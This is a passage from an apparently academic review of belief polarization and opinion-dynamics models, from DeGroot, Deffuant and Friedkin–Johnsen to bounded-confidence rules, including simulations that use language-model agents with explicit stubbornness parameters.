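When the researchers pointed out that the two tests could not both be accurate, 43% of people in the first condition became more certain, compared with 22% in the control condition. In the second condition, 63% became less certain, compared with 39%. Without the reminder, people in the first condition most often became less certain, which was the wrong direction. People took account of their starting probabilities, but many did not draw the right conclusion from them. The experiment is stronger evidence that reasonable polarization is possible than that it is common.

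### Closer scrutiny of hostile evidence

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly defends another habit, examining unwelcome evidence more closely, and contrasts it with dogmatism. A dogmatist who believes that the death penalty deters murder concludes that any evidence to the contrary must be misleading and can be ignored. This is unreasonable, partly because it makes the dogmatist's final opinion depend on which of two equally good pieces of evidence came first.

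Kelly points out that people in the death penalty experiments did not ignore the study that contradicted their view. They read it more carefully and often found real flaws. Someone who finds a flaw by looking harder, because they distrust the conclusion, has as good a reason to reject the argument as anyone else who finds it. The same applies to alternative explanations. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbour, an opponent of the death penalty is more likely to look for another cause, and if they find a plausible one, they are right to give the evidence less weight.

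The main objection is that people should allow for how hard they looked for flaws in each study. Suppose two studies each have a 50% chance of containing a flaw, and a reader would find 80% of the flaws in a hostile study but only 20% of those in a friendly one. If the reader finds nothing wrong with either, the chance of a flaw falls to 17% for the hostile study but only to 44% for the friendly one, so the hostile study now deserves more trust. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, reports that Kelly accepts this point, so the defence covers only people who do not realise that they are being selective.

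Dorst, also a philosopher, thinks the difficulty is more general. A Bayesian's expected future belief must equal their present one. Before a draw from one of the two 70–30 bags, the belief may go to 0.7 or 0.3, but the average is still 0.5. Yet people can often predict which way their own opinions will move, for example after choosing a university where most students hold one view. In the models by Jern and colleagues, an outsider who knows the evidence can foresee that two people will move apart, but the people themselves cannot.

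Dorst's solution relies on ambiguous evidence, which leaves a person unsure how to respond to it. For example, a word puzzle might have a 50% chance of being solvable. A person who finds the word knows that the puzzle is solvable. A person who does not find it should become less confident that it is, but cannot be sure how much less, because some unsolved puzzles look more like words than others.

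| What happens | Probability | Belief without ambiguity | Belief with ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person finds the word | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| There is a word, but the person misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| There is no word | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The beliefs in the last column are more accurate, because they are higher when there is a word to find, but they rise on average. In an experiment, Dorst tossed coins and gave one group puzzles that had a solution only if the coin landed heads, and another group puzzles that had one only if it landed tails. Average confidence in heads was 57.7% in the first group and 36.3% in the second. The gap was smaller when participants instead saw marbles from urns, which gave strong or weak evidence without the puzzles' ambiguity.

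Dorst argues that looking for flaws in a study is like looking for words. A reader who finds a flaw knows how to react to the study, while one who finds none is left unsure. On this view, since people are better at finding flaws in arguments they disagree with, examining those is the most useful thing they can do at any given moment. But Dorst concedes that over a lifetime a person would expect to be more accurate by examining both sides equally, so a choice that is sensible each time can still be a bad habit. The full version of the argument also assumes that people forget the details of each study and remember only their conclusion.

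### Holding a belief as a reason to keep it

Some philosophers go further and argue that people are entitled to keep a belief simply because they hold it. This view is usually called epistemic conservatism, and it is unrelated to "conservatism", the older psychological term for underinference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doxastic Conservatism* distinguishes three versions. Lawrence Sklar held that people may keep a hypothesis after learning of an equally good rival. Gilbert Harman held that they may keep any belief until they have a special reason to give it up. Roderick Chisholm held that believing something creates a weak presumption in its favour.

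Harman appealed to experiments like the one in which students kept their opinion of their ability after learning that their test scores were invented. People rarely remember why they came to hold a belief, and Harman thought it unrealistic to require them to keep track of their original reasons. On this reading, the students did not realise that their opinion still rested on the invented scores, so they saw no reason to drop it.

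The original experiments only partly support this. The researchers withdrew the scores in the same session, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The results for students who received a longer debriefing fit the principle better. The debriefing gave them a special reason to drop the belief, and they usually did.

David Christensen objected to the general principle that having a belief is a reason to keep it. In his example, a person tosses a coin and, without looking, decides to believe that it landed tails. Having that belief is no reason to keep it. Christensen contrasts this with someone who believes that India has more people than the United States but has forgotten where they learned it. That person can reasonably keep the belief, but only because they also believe that the source was reliable and that nobody has contradicted it since. Roger White added that if people should protect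 the beliefs they already have, they should also avoid anything that might change their minds, which nobody wants to defend.

In Kevin McCain's revised version, a belief loses this protection when there are better reasons for the opposite belief, or when the reasons are equally good and the opposite belief fits at least as well with the person's other beliefs. This avoids most of the counterexamples. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the justification then comes mostly from evidence and coherence, and merely holding the belief adds little.

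Even if the principle is right, it does not specify how far a person should revise a belief when contrary evidence arrives, so it cannot justify any particular value of c or α. It also fits the chip experiments badly. Participants in those experiments usually give their prior too little weight, although that prior was a number the experimenter supplied rather than an opinion they had held for years.

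### Inconsistent answers

All these defences rely on something the experimenter did not measure, such as a participant's trust or background beliefs. Researchers can avoid that problem by comparing two answers from the same person. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, people tended to underreact to a growth figure when judging the firm and to overreact to the same figure when forecasting. Someone who distrusts the figure should discount it in both cases.

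The same applies to participants who lowered their estimate after the experimenter drew no beads at all. An empty draw has a likelihood ratio of 1 whether a participant is trusting or suspicious, so it gives no reason to change the estimate.

Jern and colleagues also describe a pattern that no background belief can justify, in which a person becomes more convinced whatever the evidence turns out to be. Their example is a gambler who grows surer that a roulette wheel favours red after every spin, whichever colour comes up. In Guess and Coppock's death penalty experiment, both sides moved, on average, towards the evidence they had been assigned to read, so at least the average participant did not behave like the gambler.

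## Model parameters for uniformly slow change

A modeller can make agents revise their opinions slowly without settling whether people are right to do so, but must choose a rule. The simplest rules slow an agent down regardless of the message or its sender. Some of these rules only delay agreement and others prevent it, and in one family of models, agents that revise their opinions more slowly can agree sooner.

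An example with two agents helps to compare these parameters. The agents hold opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and repeatedly tell each other their opinions.

### Self-weight in DeGroot's model

In 1974 the American statistician Morris DeGroot described a group whose members keep replacing their opinions with a weighted average of everybody's, including their own:

new opinion = s × own opinion + (1 − s) × weighted average of the others' opinions

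A higher self-weight s makes agents change their opinions more slowly. Chuang and Rogers (2023), in *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics*, show that updating with a self-weight is the averaging rule with an influence weight α of 1 − s. The average α of 0.2 to 0.4 in most of the advice experiments therefore corresponds to a self-weight of 0.6 to 0.8.

According to Chuang and Rogers, modellers cite several psychological theories for the rule. One is information integration theory, which holds that people combine pieces of information by weighting them. Another is cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that conflicting beliefs cause discomfort that people try to reduce. These theories offer reasons why people might move towards others' opinions, but they do not provide a value for s.

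Averaging itself has more direct support. Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity*, cite experiments in which versions of DeGroot's rule predicted people's beliefs better than purely Bayesian models did. They also cite a proof that DeGroot's rule is the only one that satisfies four assumptions about how people learn. One is imperfect recall, meaning that people use each other's latest opinions without remembering how those opinions arose.

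As in the plain averaging model, a connected group eventually agrees, but differences in self-weight between agents affect the opinion it settles on. If an agent at 0.2 moves 10% of the way toward the other at each exchange, and an agent at 0.8 moves 30%, they agree on 0.35, because the slower agent's initial opinion counts three times as much. If both move at the same speed, they agree on 0.5.

Parasnis and colleagues study a version in which agents also receive evidence of their own, and the self-weight applies to the agent's opinion after a correct Bayesian update. Suppose an agent with a self-weight of 0.8 draws a red chip from one of the 70–30 bags, and its only neighbour still thinks the two bags equally likely. The agent's new belief is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.66. An experimenter who did not know about the neighbour would calculate an evidence weight c of 0.78 and report underinference.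 The agents still learn the truth eventually if they hear from one another often enough and their combined evidence can distinguish the possibilities.

### The convergence parameter in Deffuant's model

In *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents* (Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, 2000), agents meet in random pairs. If their opinions differ by less than a confidence bound, each moves a fraction μ of the way toward the other's opinion. This convergence parameter is the same as the influence weight α. It lies between 0 and 0.5, and at 0.5 both agents adopt the average of their two opinions.

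Suppose the bound is wide enough for the agents at 0.2 and 0.8 to influence each other. Each exchange multiplies the gap between them by 1 − 2μ. With a μ of 0.1, the gap shrinks by a fifth each time and falls below 0.01 after 19 exchanges. With a μ of 0.3, it takes five. The agents converge on 0.5 in both cases, so a smaller μ only delays agreement.

Deffuant and colleagues offer reasons for the confidence bound, such as conflicting interests or social pressure, but none for any value of μ. They found that the bound determined how many camps formed, while μ and the number of agents affected only how long the simulation took to settle and how widely the final opinions varied between runs. The review *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) describes the effects of μ and the bound in the same way.

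Modellers have therefore tended to choose μ for convenience. Some set it to 0.5 because it mainly affects convergence time, as *Convergence Properties of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* (2019) reports. *The charm of independent voters* (2025) keeps μ at 0.2 because a lower value would slow the simulation without changing the overall results. Yet *Further results on consensus formation in the Deffuant model* (2013) describes a μ near 0 as "a strong reluctance to change one's mind", which is a psychological claim. A μ of 0.5 describes someone who gives a stranger's opinion as much weight as their own, which few people in the advice experiments did.

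How slowly agents change matters little if the modeller wants only the number of camps, but it matters more for predicting individuals. When Deffuant and colleagues made agents change ten times more slowly, an agent who started near the midpoint between two future camps usually joined the nearer one, while fast agents could end up in either. This is probably because a single chance meeting can move a fast agent most of the way into a camp, while the effects of a slow agent's chance meetings average out.

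*Convergence of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* (2024) reports simulations of 20 agents with opinions on two issues. Raising every agent's weight μ made opinions settle sooner but hardly changed where they settled. The group was less likely to agree when the weights varied between agents than when every agent had the average weight. Since real people differ in how far they move, using a single average μ may make a simulated population agree too often.

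### A lasting weight on the initial opinion

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, agents average as in DeGroot's model but also keep returning to where they started:

new opinion = (1 − θ) × weighted average of everyone's opinions + θ × initial opinion

The stubbornness θ ranges from 0, which gives DeGroot's model, to 1, which describes an agent who never changes opinion. Suppose the agents who start at 0.2 and 0.8 weight their current opinions equally in the average and both have θ = 0.5. The average is 0.5, so after one round they are at 0.35 and 0.65. The average is still 0.5, so their opinions stop changing and the gap of 0.3 remains.

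*Intransigence or compromise* (2026) states the standard result that, in any connected group with some stubbornness, each final opinion is a fixed mixture of everyone's initial opinions. In the example, each agent's final opinion is three-quarters its own initial opinion and one-quarter the other's.

Even slight stubbornness makes the final gap between two agents depend on how fast they change their opinions. Suppose θ is 0.05 and each agent moves 10% of the way to the other's opinion before the pull back applies. The gap settles at 0.125. If they move 30% of the way, it settles at about 0.05. The gap is wider for slower agents because the pull back reverses a larger share of each move before the next exchange. Without the pull back, speed would affect only how long the agents take to agree. A modeller therefore cannot choose α for convenience in a model that includes stubbornness.

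The usual justification for the stubbornness parameter is that groups often fail to agree. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), for example, introduces the term by noting that agents unwilling to abandon their initial opinions have difficulty reaching consensus. This is weak support, because a confidence bound also produces lasting disagreement. The panel surveys and persuasion experiments are better evidence. In the surveys, most people's answers varied around a settled position, and in the experiments, most of the effect disappeared within weeks.

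Neither shows that people return to the model's anchor, which is the agent's opinion when the simulation began. If a modeller started the simulation the day after a successful advertising campaign, the agents would remain anchored to their new opinions indefinitely, although real audiences would probably drift back to their old ones.

### Inertia in the voter model

Agents in the voter model hold one of two opinions. At each step, a randomly chosen agent copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. Because there is no position between the two opinions, an agent cannot change slowly by moving partway. Modellers instead slow change with an inertia parameter, ν, which multiplies the chance of switching by 1 − ν.

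If every agent has the same fixed inertia ν, the model behaves exactly as before but takes 1/(1 − ν) times as long. An inertia of 0.5 doubles the time to consensus, and 0.9 multiplies it by ten. Stark, Tessone and Schweitzer (2009), in *Slower is faster*, checked this by simulating 900 voters on a grid. They suggest that inertia in people could mean conviction or the habit of carrying on as before even when a change would be better.

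Inertia that grows with time can instead speed up consensus. Stark, Tessone and Schweitzer (2007), in *Decelerating microdynamics can accelerate macrodynamics in the voter model*, assumed that agents become less likely to change an opinion the longer they hold it. In their simulations, inertia rose steadily from 0 to a maximum of 0.9 and fell back to 0 whenever an agent switched. When inertia grew at a moderate rate, the population reached consensus faster than with no inertia, although the researchers had expected slower agents to take longer to agree.

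The ordinary voter model has no tendency to move towards either opinion. Suppose 60% of agents hold opinion A and 40% hold B. In a round where each agent updates once on average, about 24% of the population (0.6 × 0.4) switches from A to B, and about 24% (0.4 × 0.6) switches from B to A. The shares change only by chance, so in a large population it takes a long time for one opinion to disappear.

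Growing inertia breaks this balance. Once A has a small lead by chance, its holders switch less often, so they have held their opinion longer on average and have more inertia. If the average inertia is 0.5 among A's holders and 0.3 among B's, 12% of the population leaves A in a round, while 16.8% leaves B. A gains almost five points, and its larger lead produces further gains.

If inertia grows too quickly, the same mechanism delays consensus, because the remaining holders of B also become entrenched before A can recruit them. Consensus is therefore fastest when inertia grows at a moderate rate. The larger side does not always win. In *Slower is faster*, Stark and colleagues model agents that have no inertia just after switching and a fixed amount afterwards. They show that a minority gains ground whenever a large enough share of its members has acquired this inertia.

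The effect was strongest where agents had many neighbours. It hardly appeared on a line, where each agent has two neighbours. On a four-dimensional grid, where each agent has eight, the time to consensus at the best growth rate rose as the population size to the power 0.3, whereas in the ordinary voter model it rises in proportion to the population. With 16 times as many agents, consensus would therefore take about 2.3 times as long, instead of 16 times.

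Some psychological evidence fits growing inertia. People's learning rates fell from one day to the next when they received feedback on unfamiliar abilities, and people who saw a group's answers moved less after the second exchange than after the first. Neither study compared people by how long they had held their present opinion, which determines inertia in the model. People in the advice experiments also seldom copied another answer outright. The speeding-up occurs in the model, but there is little reason yet to expect it in real populations.

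In *Social consensus and tipping points with opinion inertia*, Doyle, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2014) define inertia as the number of times in a row an agent must hear the opposite opinion before it switches. Hearing its own opinion once resets the count to zero. They attribute the reset to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour beliefs that agree with one's current position.

Requiring an agent to have several opposing encounters in a row before it changes its opinion slows change far more for agents who mostly meet others who agree with them than for agents who are outnumbered. In an evenly split population, an agent who needs three opposing encounters in a row changes its opinion after 14 encounters on average, compared with two for an agent who needs only one. If just 20% of the agents it meets hold the opposite opinion, the averages are 155 and five.

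In the simulations, a minority opinion could take over the population if its holders needed three or more consecutive encounters with the other side to be converted, while everyone else needed only two. The minority had to exceed a critical size, which shrank towards zero as its holders became harder to convert. When both sides were equally hard to convert, an opinion could win only if it started with a majority.

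### Prior strength and forgetting

A person with a lot of information has good reason to change less after hearing one more opinion. Models of Bayesian agents represent this with a prior strength, the number of opinions that an agent's starting view counts as. If the starting view counts as nine opinions, the first opinion the agent hears is one of ten, so the agent moves a tenth of the way toward it.

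Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2008), in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, used this idea to interpret the weight an agent gives its own view, 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of opinions the agent takes into account, including the new one. If the agent counts all past opinions equally, n rises by one at each encounter, and the agent gives each new opinion less weight than the last. Counting only recent opinions, which makes sense when older ones may be out of date, keeps n constant.

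The argument is about what a sensible person would do, and some experimental results agree with it. Among students who estimated historical dates, the better informed had an average α of 0.20 and the less informed had an average of 0.33. On this reading, the better-informed students gave their own estimates the weight of four opinions, and the less informed gave theirs the weight of two.

Hardening delays agreement much more than a fixed μ does. If the agents at 0.2 and 0.8 each start with a prior strength of nine, their first exchange is identical to one with a μ of 0.1, but their later steps shrink, and they need 58 exchanges instead of 19 to bring the gap below 0.01. They still agree in the end, because the relative weight of their initial opinions shrinks toward zero as they hear more.

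Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, added forgetting, which changes the outcome. Their agents keep two running counts, one for each side of a question. An agent's belief is the count for one side divided by the total, and the total at the start is the prior strength, κ. Each remark an agent hears adds one unit of evidence, split between the sides according to how strongly it supports each. Before adding it, the agent multiplies everything it has heard so far by a forgetting factor γ. The starting counts do not fade. The result is

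new belief = old belief + η × (remark − old belief) + ρ × (initial belief − old belief)

where η = 1/n and ρ = κ(1 − γ)/n, and n is the total count after the remark. A larger κ makes η smaller, so a stubborn agent moves less. If γ is 1, nothing fades, ρ is 0 and the agent is the hardening agent just described. If γ is below 1, the agent returns towards its initial belief, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. With the researchers' γ of 0.7 and a κ of nine, the initial belief keeps 73% of the weight permanently.

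The table shows what each rule does to the agents at 0.2 and 0.8.

| Rule | Setting | Gap between the two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deffuant | μ = 0.3 | Below 0.01 after 5 exchanges |
| Deffuant | μ = 0.1 | Below 0.01 after 19 exchanges |
| Prior strength, no forgetting | κ = 9 | Below 0.01 after 58 exchanges |
| Prior strength with forgetting | κ = 9, γ = 0.7 | Settles at 0.34 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, equal averaging | θ = 0.5 | 0.30 from the first round onwards |

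In the second, third and fourth rows, the two agents are at 0.26 and 0.74 after one exchange. An experiment that stopped there could not show whether they would agree.

The assumption that people forget what they hear but never forget their initial belief is convenient but questionable. In the chip experiments, people's beliefs drifted back towards 50% wherever they had started. The assumption is more plausible for long-held political opinions, which people have other reasons to remember and which their friends may share.

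### Language-model agents with explicit stubbornness

Researchers increasingly simulate discussions with large language models, which lets agents exchange sentences instead of numbers. In most of these simulations, the model also determines how each agent's opinion changes during the conversation. Akbar and colleagues argue against this for two reasons. First, researchers cannot specify how open to persuasion an agent is, or check it afterwards. Second, agents tend to drift towards opinions built into the model, whatever characters they are assigned, so a simulated society may agree only because the same model generates every agent's responses.

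In their design, each agent's belief is a number stored outside the language model. When an agent speaks, the model receives a description of the belief in words, such as "genuinely torn and balanced", and writes a comment of one or two sentences. A second call to the model rates how strongly the comment supports each side. The formula then updates each listener's belief, and κ controls how far it moves.

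The researchers tested this with 20 agents who discussed whether an invented town should expand its railway or keep its roads. They ran it with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Scout from Meta, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. Whether the population reached consensus or kept disagreeing depended on κ. In the runs with lasting disagreement, the final beliefs closely matched the values the Friedkin–Johnsen equations predict (R² between 0.93 and 0.99). Without forgetting, the same population reached near-consensus.

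The language models' distortions showed up in agents who believed almost anything they heard. These agents' beliefs averaged 0.50 at the start, and the average should have stayed there. It ended at 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.44 with GPT-5.4-mini, but at 0.15 with Claude and 0.01 with Llama. With Claude, a speaker's mild preference for roads reached listeners as a stronger one, and these small errors accumulated over 20 rounds. The experiment does not show whether the errors arose in writing the comments or in reading them. The pull towards their initial beliefs largely protected stubborn agents by stopping the errors from accumulating.

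The researchers also tried to recover κ from the agents' behaviour, using the speaker's true belief and the listener's change in belief. Their estimates ranked the seven settings of κ correctly with every model, but most were too low. For example, they estimated a κ of 32 at between 25 and 30. This is evidence that the conversations conveyed beliefs accurately enough for stubbornness to be detected, but not that people have a κ. Akbar and colleagues say that their simulations do not predict human opinion change. They chose γ by looking for a value at which disagreement persisted, not by measuring how fast people forget.

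Their update rule also makes a sudden tipping point, which some experiments with people have found, mathematically impossible. When they added agents who never changed their opinions, the other agents' opinions moved smoothly towards theirs as the share of unchanging agents rose from 5% to 40%.

*Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar design with human discussions. A language model extracts the arguments from each message, and a separate component scores their strength from 0 to 1. The agent then adds them up in log odds. An argument of strength s contributes log(1 + s × u), where u is the agent's uptake of evidence. A second parameter, a, multiplies the log odds of the agent's initial opinion. The two parameters therefore resemble c and d in the model that economists fit to the chip experiments. The strongest possible argument has a likelihood ratio of 2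 when u is 1, and 1.2 when u is 0.2.

A high a gives the agent a stronger initial opinion, but enough opposing arguments will overcome that opinion, so a high a differs from stubbornness in the Friedkin–Johnsen sense. In one test, agents strongly in favour of compulsory voting (+0.93 on a scale from −1 to 1) heard 15 rounds of counterarguments. When GPT-4o-mini wrote their replies, agents with an uptake of 0.2 ended at +0.81 and agents with an uptake of 1 ended at −0.49.

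The researchers then applied the formula to the messages people had received in 2,495 records of online discussions and compared its predictions with the opinions those people reported afterwards. On the scale from −1 to 1, the typical error was 0.489 for the no-change model and 0.466 for the formula, an improvement of only 5%. More than half of the participants (1,379) had not changed their answer, and 400 had moved against the arguments they received. The best single setting was a low uptake with a moderate a, but the best settings differed greatly between people who moved with the arguments and those who did not move. Yang and colleagues could identify these groups only from people's final answers, so the separate settings explain the existing records but do not help predict new ones.

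Other simulations with language models borrow the same parameters. *ScioMind* (2026) includes a tendency to stay near one's earlier beliefs and traces it to the Friedkin–Johnsen model. In that model, nobody can end up outside the range of the group's initial opinions. But *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some families of language models, left to themselves, do leave that range, because the position that pulls them back is not the one they first stated.

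### Retention in models of scientific communities

Models of scientists use similar parameters for commitment to a theory. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, simulated researchers choosing between two eighteenth-century accounts of burning. According to one, burning substances release a material called phlogiston, and according to the other they take in oxygen. Each theory comes with fixed starting assumptions about what an experiment should show. After every observation, an agent's beliefs within a theory slide part of the way back towards those assumptions:

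log of new belief = ω × log of belief after the evidence + (1 − ω) × log of starting assumption

The formula also includes a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The retention parameter ω is 1 for an agent who keeps everything it learns and 0 for one who forgets it at once. When ω is below 1, it limits how much an agent can learn. If each observation carries the same amount of evidence, the accumulated total settles at ω/(1 − ω) observations' worth. With the ω of 0.3 that the researchers used in one experiment, the total settles at 0.43 of a single observation.

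The arithmetic is the same as for someone in a chip experiment who underweights the prior at each step, except that the agent returns to the theory's assumptions instead of 50%. Hallgren and colleagues use it to represent the persistence of background commitments. They do not take ω from measurements of scientists.

Their agents also take time to change theories, for another reason. In one run, the evidence favoured phlogiston for 80 rounds and then switched to oxygen. The agents went through a period of uncertainty before they changed sides, because new observations had to cancel the accumulated support for phlogiston. The retention parameter does not apply to that support. The agents were counting all the evidence for each theory, old and new, though an observer who saw only the delay might attribute it to stubbornness.

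### Individual speed and the number of encounters

Data on real opinions seldom include how often people discuss an issue, which makes it hard to estimate how far their opinions move in each discussion. If two people follow Deffuant's rule and their opinions are 0.6 apart one year and 0.2 apart the next, many combinations of the number of discussions and the movement per discussion fit that change.

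| Exchanges during the year | μ that fits the data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.011 |

All three versions predict a gap of 0.07 after another year, and they also agree on the gap if the two people start to talk twice as often. They differ on the effect of one additional conversation, which would move each person a third of the way towards the other in the first version and about 1% of the way in the last. This difference matters for predicting the effect of a single leaflet or television debate, but not for extending a trend.

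The other rules have the same problem. In the voter model, 10 encounters without inertia produce as many switches on average as 20 with an inertia of 0.5. Weisbuch and colleagues warn that time in their formulas counts only the occasions when an agent changes its opinion. To convert it into calendar time, a modeller must know how often agents meet and how often a meeting has an effect.

With prior strength, the past matters too. In Akbar and colleagues' model without forgetting, an agent who moves a fraction η of the way towards a remark has a prior strength of

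κ = 1/η − m − 1

where m is the number of remarks it has already heard. Someone who moves a tenth of the way could have a κ of nine and be hearing about the topic for the first time, or have a κ of four and have heard five remarks before. Akbar and colleagues could estimate κ because their computer had logged every remark.

A modeller can avoid this problem by taking α from an experiment and estimating only the number of encounters, but the results can be strange. If α is 0.3 and the gap between two groups shrinks by 5% a year, the formula implies one influential exchange about every 18 years. People plainly talk more often than that. Perhaps most conversations have no influence, or people drift back after each one, or strangers' estimates of dates and distances move people more than political talk does. A modeller cannot tell which of these explanations is right from the size of the gap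 each year.

*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* points out that when researchers fit the network weights between agents together with the other parameters, the estimates mix an agent's own readiness to change with its position in the network. An agent may seem slow to change because it resists influence or because few other agents influence it.

Models are even harder to tell apart when the data are coarse. *Approximate Simulation-Based Verification of Compatibility of the Friedkin-Johnsen Model with Binary Observations* (2026) deals with data in which people report only whether their opinion is above some threshold, such as 0.5. With that threshold, the agents who start at 0.2 and 0.8 answer no and yes in every round whether they ignore each other completely, are stubborn and settle at 0.35 and 0.65, or follow Deffuant's rule with a μ of 0.1 and are less than 0.01 apart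 after 19 exchanges.

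## Model parameters for selective resistance

An agent with a low influence weight α resists every message equally. In other models, resistance depends on the message, so an agent moves readily towards one opinion and ignores, rejects or misreads another. Selective resistance can leave a population permanently divided even if no agent is stubborn, so the choice of rule affects where opinions end up as well as how fast they change. Few modellers have measured these parameters.

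### The confidence bound

In Deffuant's model, an agent moves a fraction μ of the way towards another agent's opinion only if their opinions are less than ε apart. When ε is 0.5, agents at 0.2 and 0.8 are 0.6 apart, so neither moves when they meet, however high μ is.

Two agents whose opinions are too far apart to influence each other can still reach agreement through agents with opinions between theirs. With a bound of 0.5, an agent at 0.2 and one at 0.8 ignore each other, but both respond to one at 0.5. When Weisbuch and colleagues gave 2,000 agents this bound and spread their opinions evenly between 0 and 1, all of them converged on the average. In these simulations, any bound above 0.3 produced consensus. Below that, a bound of ε gave roughly 1/(2ε) large clusters, rounded down, so a bound of 0.2 gave two.

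Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, studied a version in which every agent simultaneously adopts the average of all opinions within ε of its own. In single runs with 625 agents, 38 different opinions survived when ε was 0.01, two when it was 0.15 and one when it was 0.25.

A population can split even if each agent starts within the bound of its neighbours on the scale. For example, six agents spaced 0.2 apart can split when the bound is exactly 0.2.

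| Round | Opinions of the six agents |
|---|---|
| Start | 0, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 1 |
| 1 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80, 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.19, 0.26, 0.41, 0.59, 0.74, 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.31, 0.31, 0.38, 0.62, 0.69, 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.67, 0.67, 0.67 |

The outermost agents are influenced only by opinions nearer the middle, so they move inwards and form clusters. These clusters then pull the two middle agents away from each other. After round 5 those two are 0.24 apart, and in this model a split is permanent.

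Weisbuch and colleagues suggest that the bound could reflect how unsure agents are of their own opinions, with each agent considering only views within its range of uncertainty. The advice experiments gave little sign of such a sharp cut-off. Hegselmann and Krause ran the model with 40 values of ε from 0.01 to 0.4, but neither team measured ε.

A few unusual agents can also change the outcome. Weisbuch and colleagues gave 192 agents a bound of 0.2 and eight agents a bound of 0.4. Two camps formed, as the narrower bound would predict, but the eight agents kept interacting with both camps and slowly drew them together, until a single cluster remained after about 60 meetings per agent. A bound that shrinks as agents hear more opinions and grow surer of their own can prevent consensus. In one run that began with a bound of 0.5, wide enough for consensus, most agents ended in two clusters at 0.42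 and 0.60.

People may also give way when they are outnumbered. In *Modeling confirmation bias and peer pressure in opinion dynamics*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) simulated 50,000 agents, some of whom listened to all their neighbours whenever fewer than half of those neighbours had opinions within the bound. With bounds between 0.16 and 0.2, at most 5% of agents had to behave this way to bring about consensus. With narrower bounds, even 50% were not enough. The researchers assumed these values too.

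The same idea appears in models of misinformation. In the simplest rule in *Cognitive cascades* (Rabb, Cowen and colleagues, 2021), agents hold one of seven degrees of belief in a claim, such as that COVID-19 is a hoax. They adopt the belief expressed in a message outright if it is close enough to their own. The researchers report that their fuller model reproduces the broad pattern of American polls in 2020, when beliefs about the virus were partisan and barely changed. That is weak support for the rule, because stubborn agents would also produce stable divisions. Outright adoption was also rare in most of the advice experiments.

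### Zones of acceptance and rejection

An agent outside the confidence bound has no effect. Social judgment theory, which the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland published in 1961, allows for a negative effect. According to the theory, people move towards positions in their "latitude of acceptance", move away from positions in their "latitude of rejection", and do not respond to those in between. Jager and Amblard (2004), in *Uniformity, Bipolarization and Pluriformity Captured as Generic Stylized Behavior*, turned this into a rule with two thresholds, U and T, for an agent with opinion x who meets one with opinion y on a scale from −1 to 1:

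change in x = μ × (y − x) if the distance is less than U

change in x = μ × (x − y) if the distance is greater than T

Agents at −0.6 and 0.6 on this scale correspond to agents at 0.2 and 0.8 on the other. With a U of 0.4, a T of 0.6 and a μ of 0.1, they repel each other. They move to −0.72 and 0.72 in the first exchange and reach the ends of the scale in the third.

Jager and Amblard simulated 400 agents that started evenly spread over the scale and met at random. The table gives their results and the chance, which follows from the thresholds, that two agents attract or repel each other at their first meeting.

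| U | T | Attract | Repel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.6 | 84% | 4% | Consensus at the average |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 51% | 16% | Groups at both ends and in the middle |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 36% | 49% | Two groups, one at each end |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 19% | 4% | Five groups, including one at each end |

In the last row, only agents near opposite ends of the scale repel each other, but this is enough to create two extreme groups. An agent at 0.7 cannot stay there, because each meeting with an agent at −1 pushes it outwards.

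The gap between U and T represents how much people care about an issue. People who care a great deal have little room for indifference, so T is close to U. Jager and Amblard use this case, the third row of the table, to represent a crisis. They tried every pair of thresholds in steps of 0.1 but did not measure either threshold. They wrote that psychologists had tested the theory extensively in small laboratory settings but not in whole populations.

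The rejection zone is doubtful, because most experiments on corrections found no movement away from the message, and people in the advice experiments seldom moved away from an estimate. Setting T to 2, the full width of the scale, removes repulsion and turns the model back into Deffuant's. A modeller who uses a lower T should have evidence of repulsion on the issue being modelled, since a small amount of repulsion changes the result so much.

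### Gradual loss of influence and the order of messages

Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, replaced the sharp thresholds with a smooth rule. An agent's opinion is a set of probabilities, one for each possible answer. On hearing another agent's probabilities, it first averages the two sets and then pulls the result back towards its own:

new p is proportional to √(p × [w × p + (1 − w) × q])

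Here p is the agent's probability for an answer, q is the other agent's, and w is the weight the agent gives its own view. The paper calls this weight ε, but it is not a confidence bound. Suppose the agent thinks rain has a 20% chance, hears 80% from the other agent, and has a w of 0.5. The weighted averages are 50% for rain and 50% for no rain. Multiplying each average by the agent's original probability and taking the square root gives √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.32 for rain and √(0.8 × 0.5) = 0.63 for no rain, so the new probability of rain is 0.32/(0.32 + 0.63), or about 33%.

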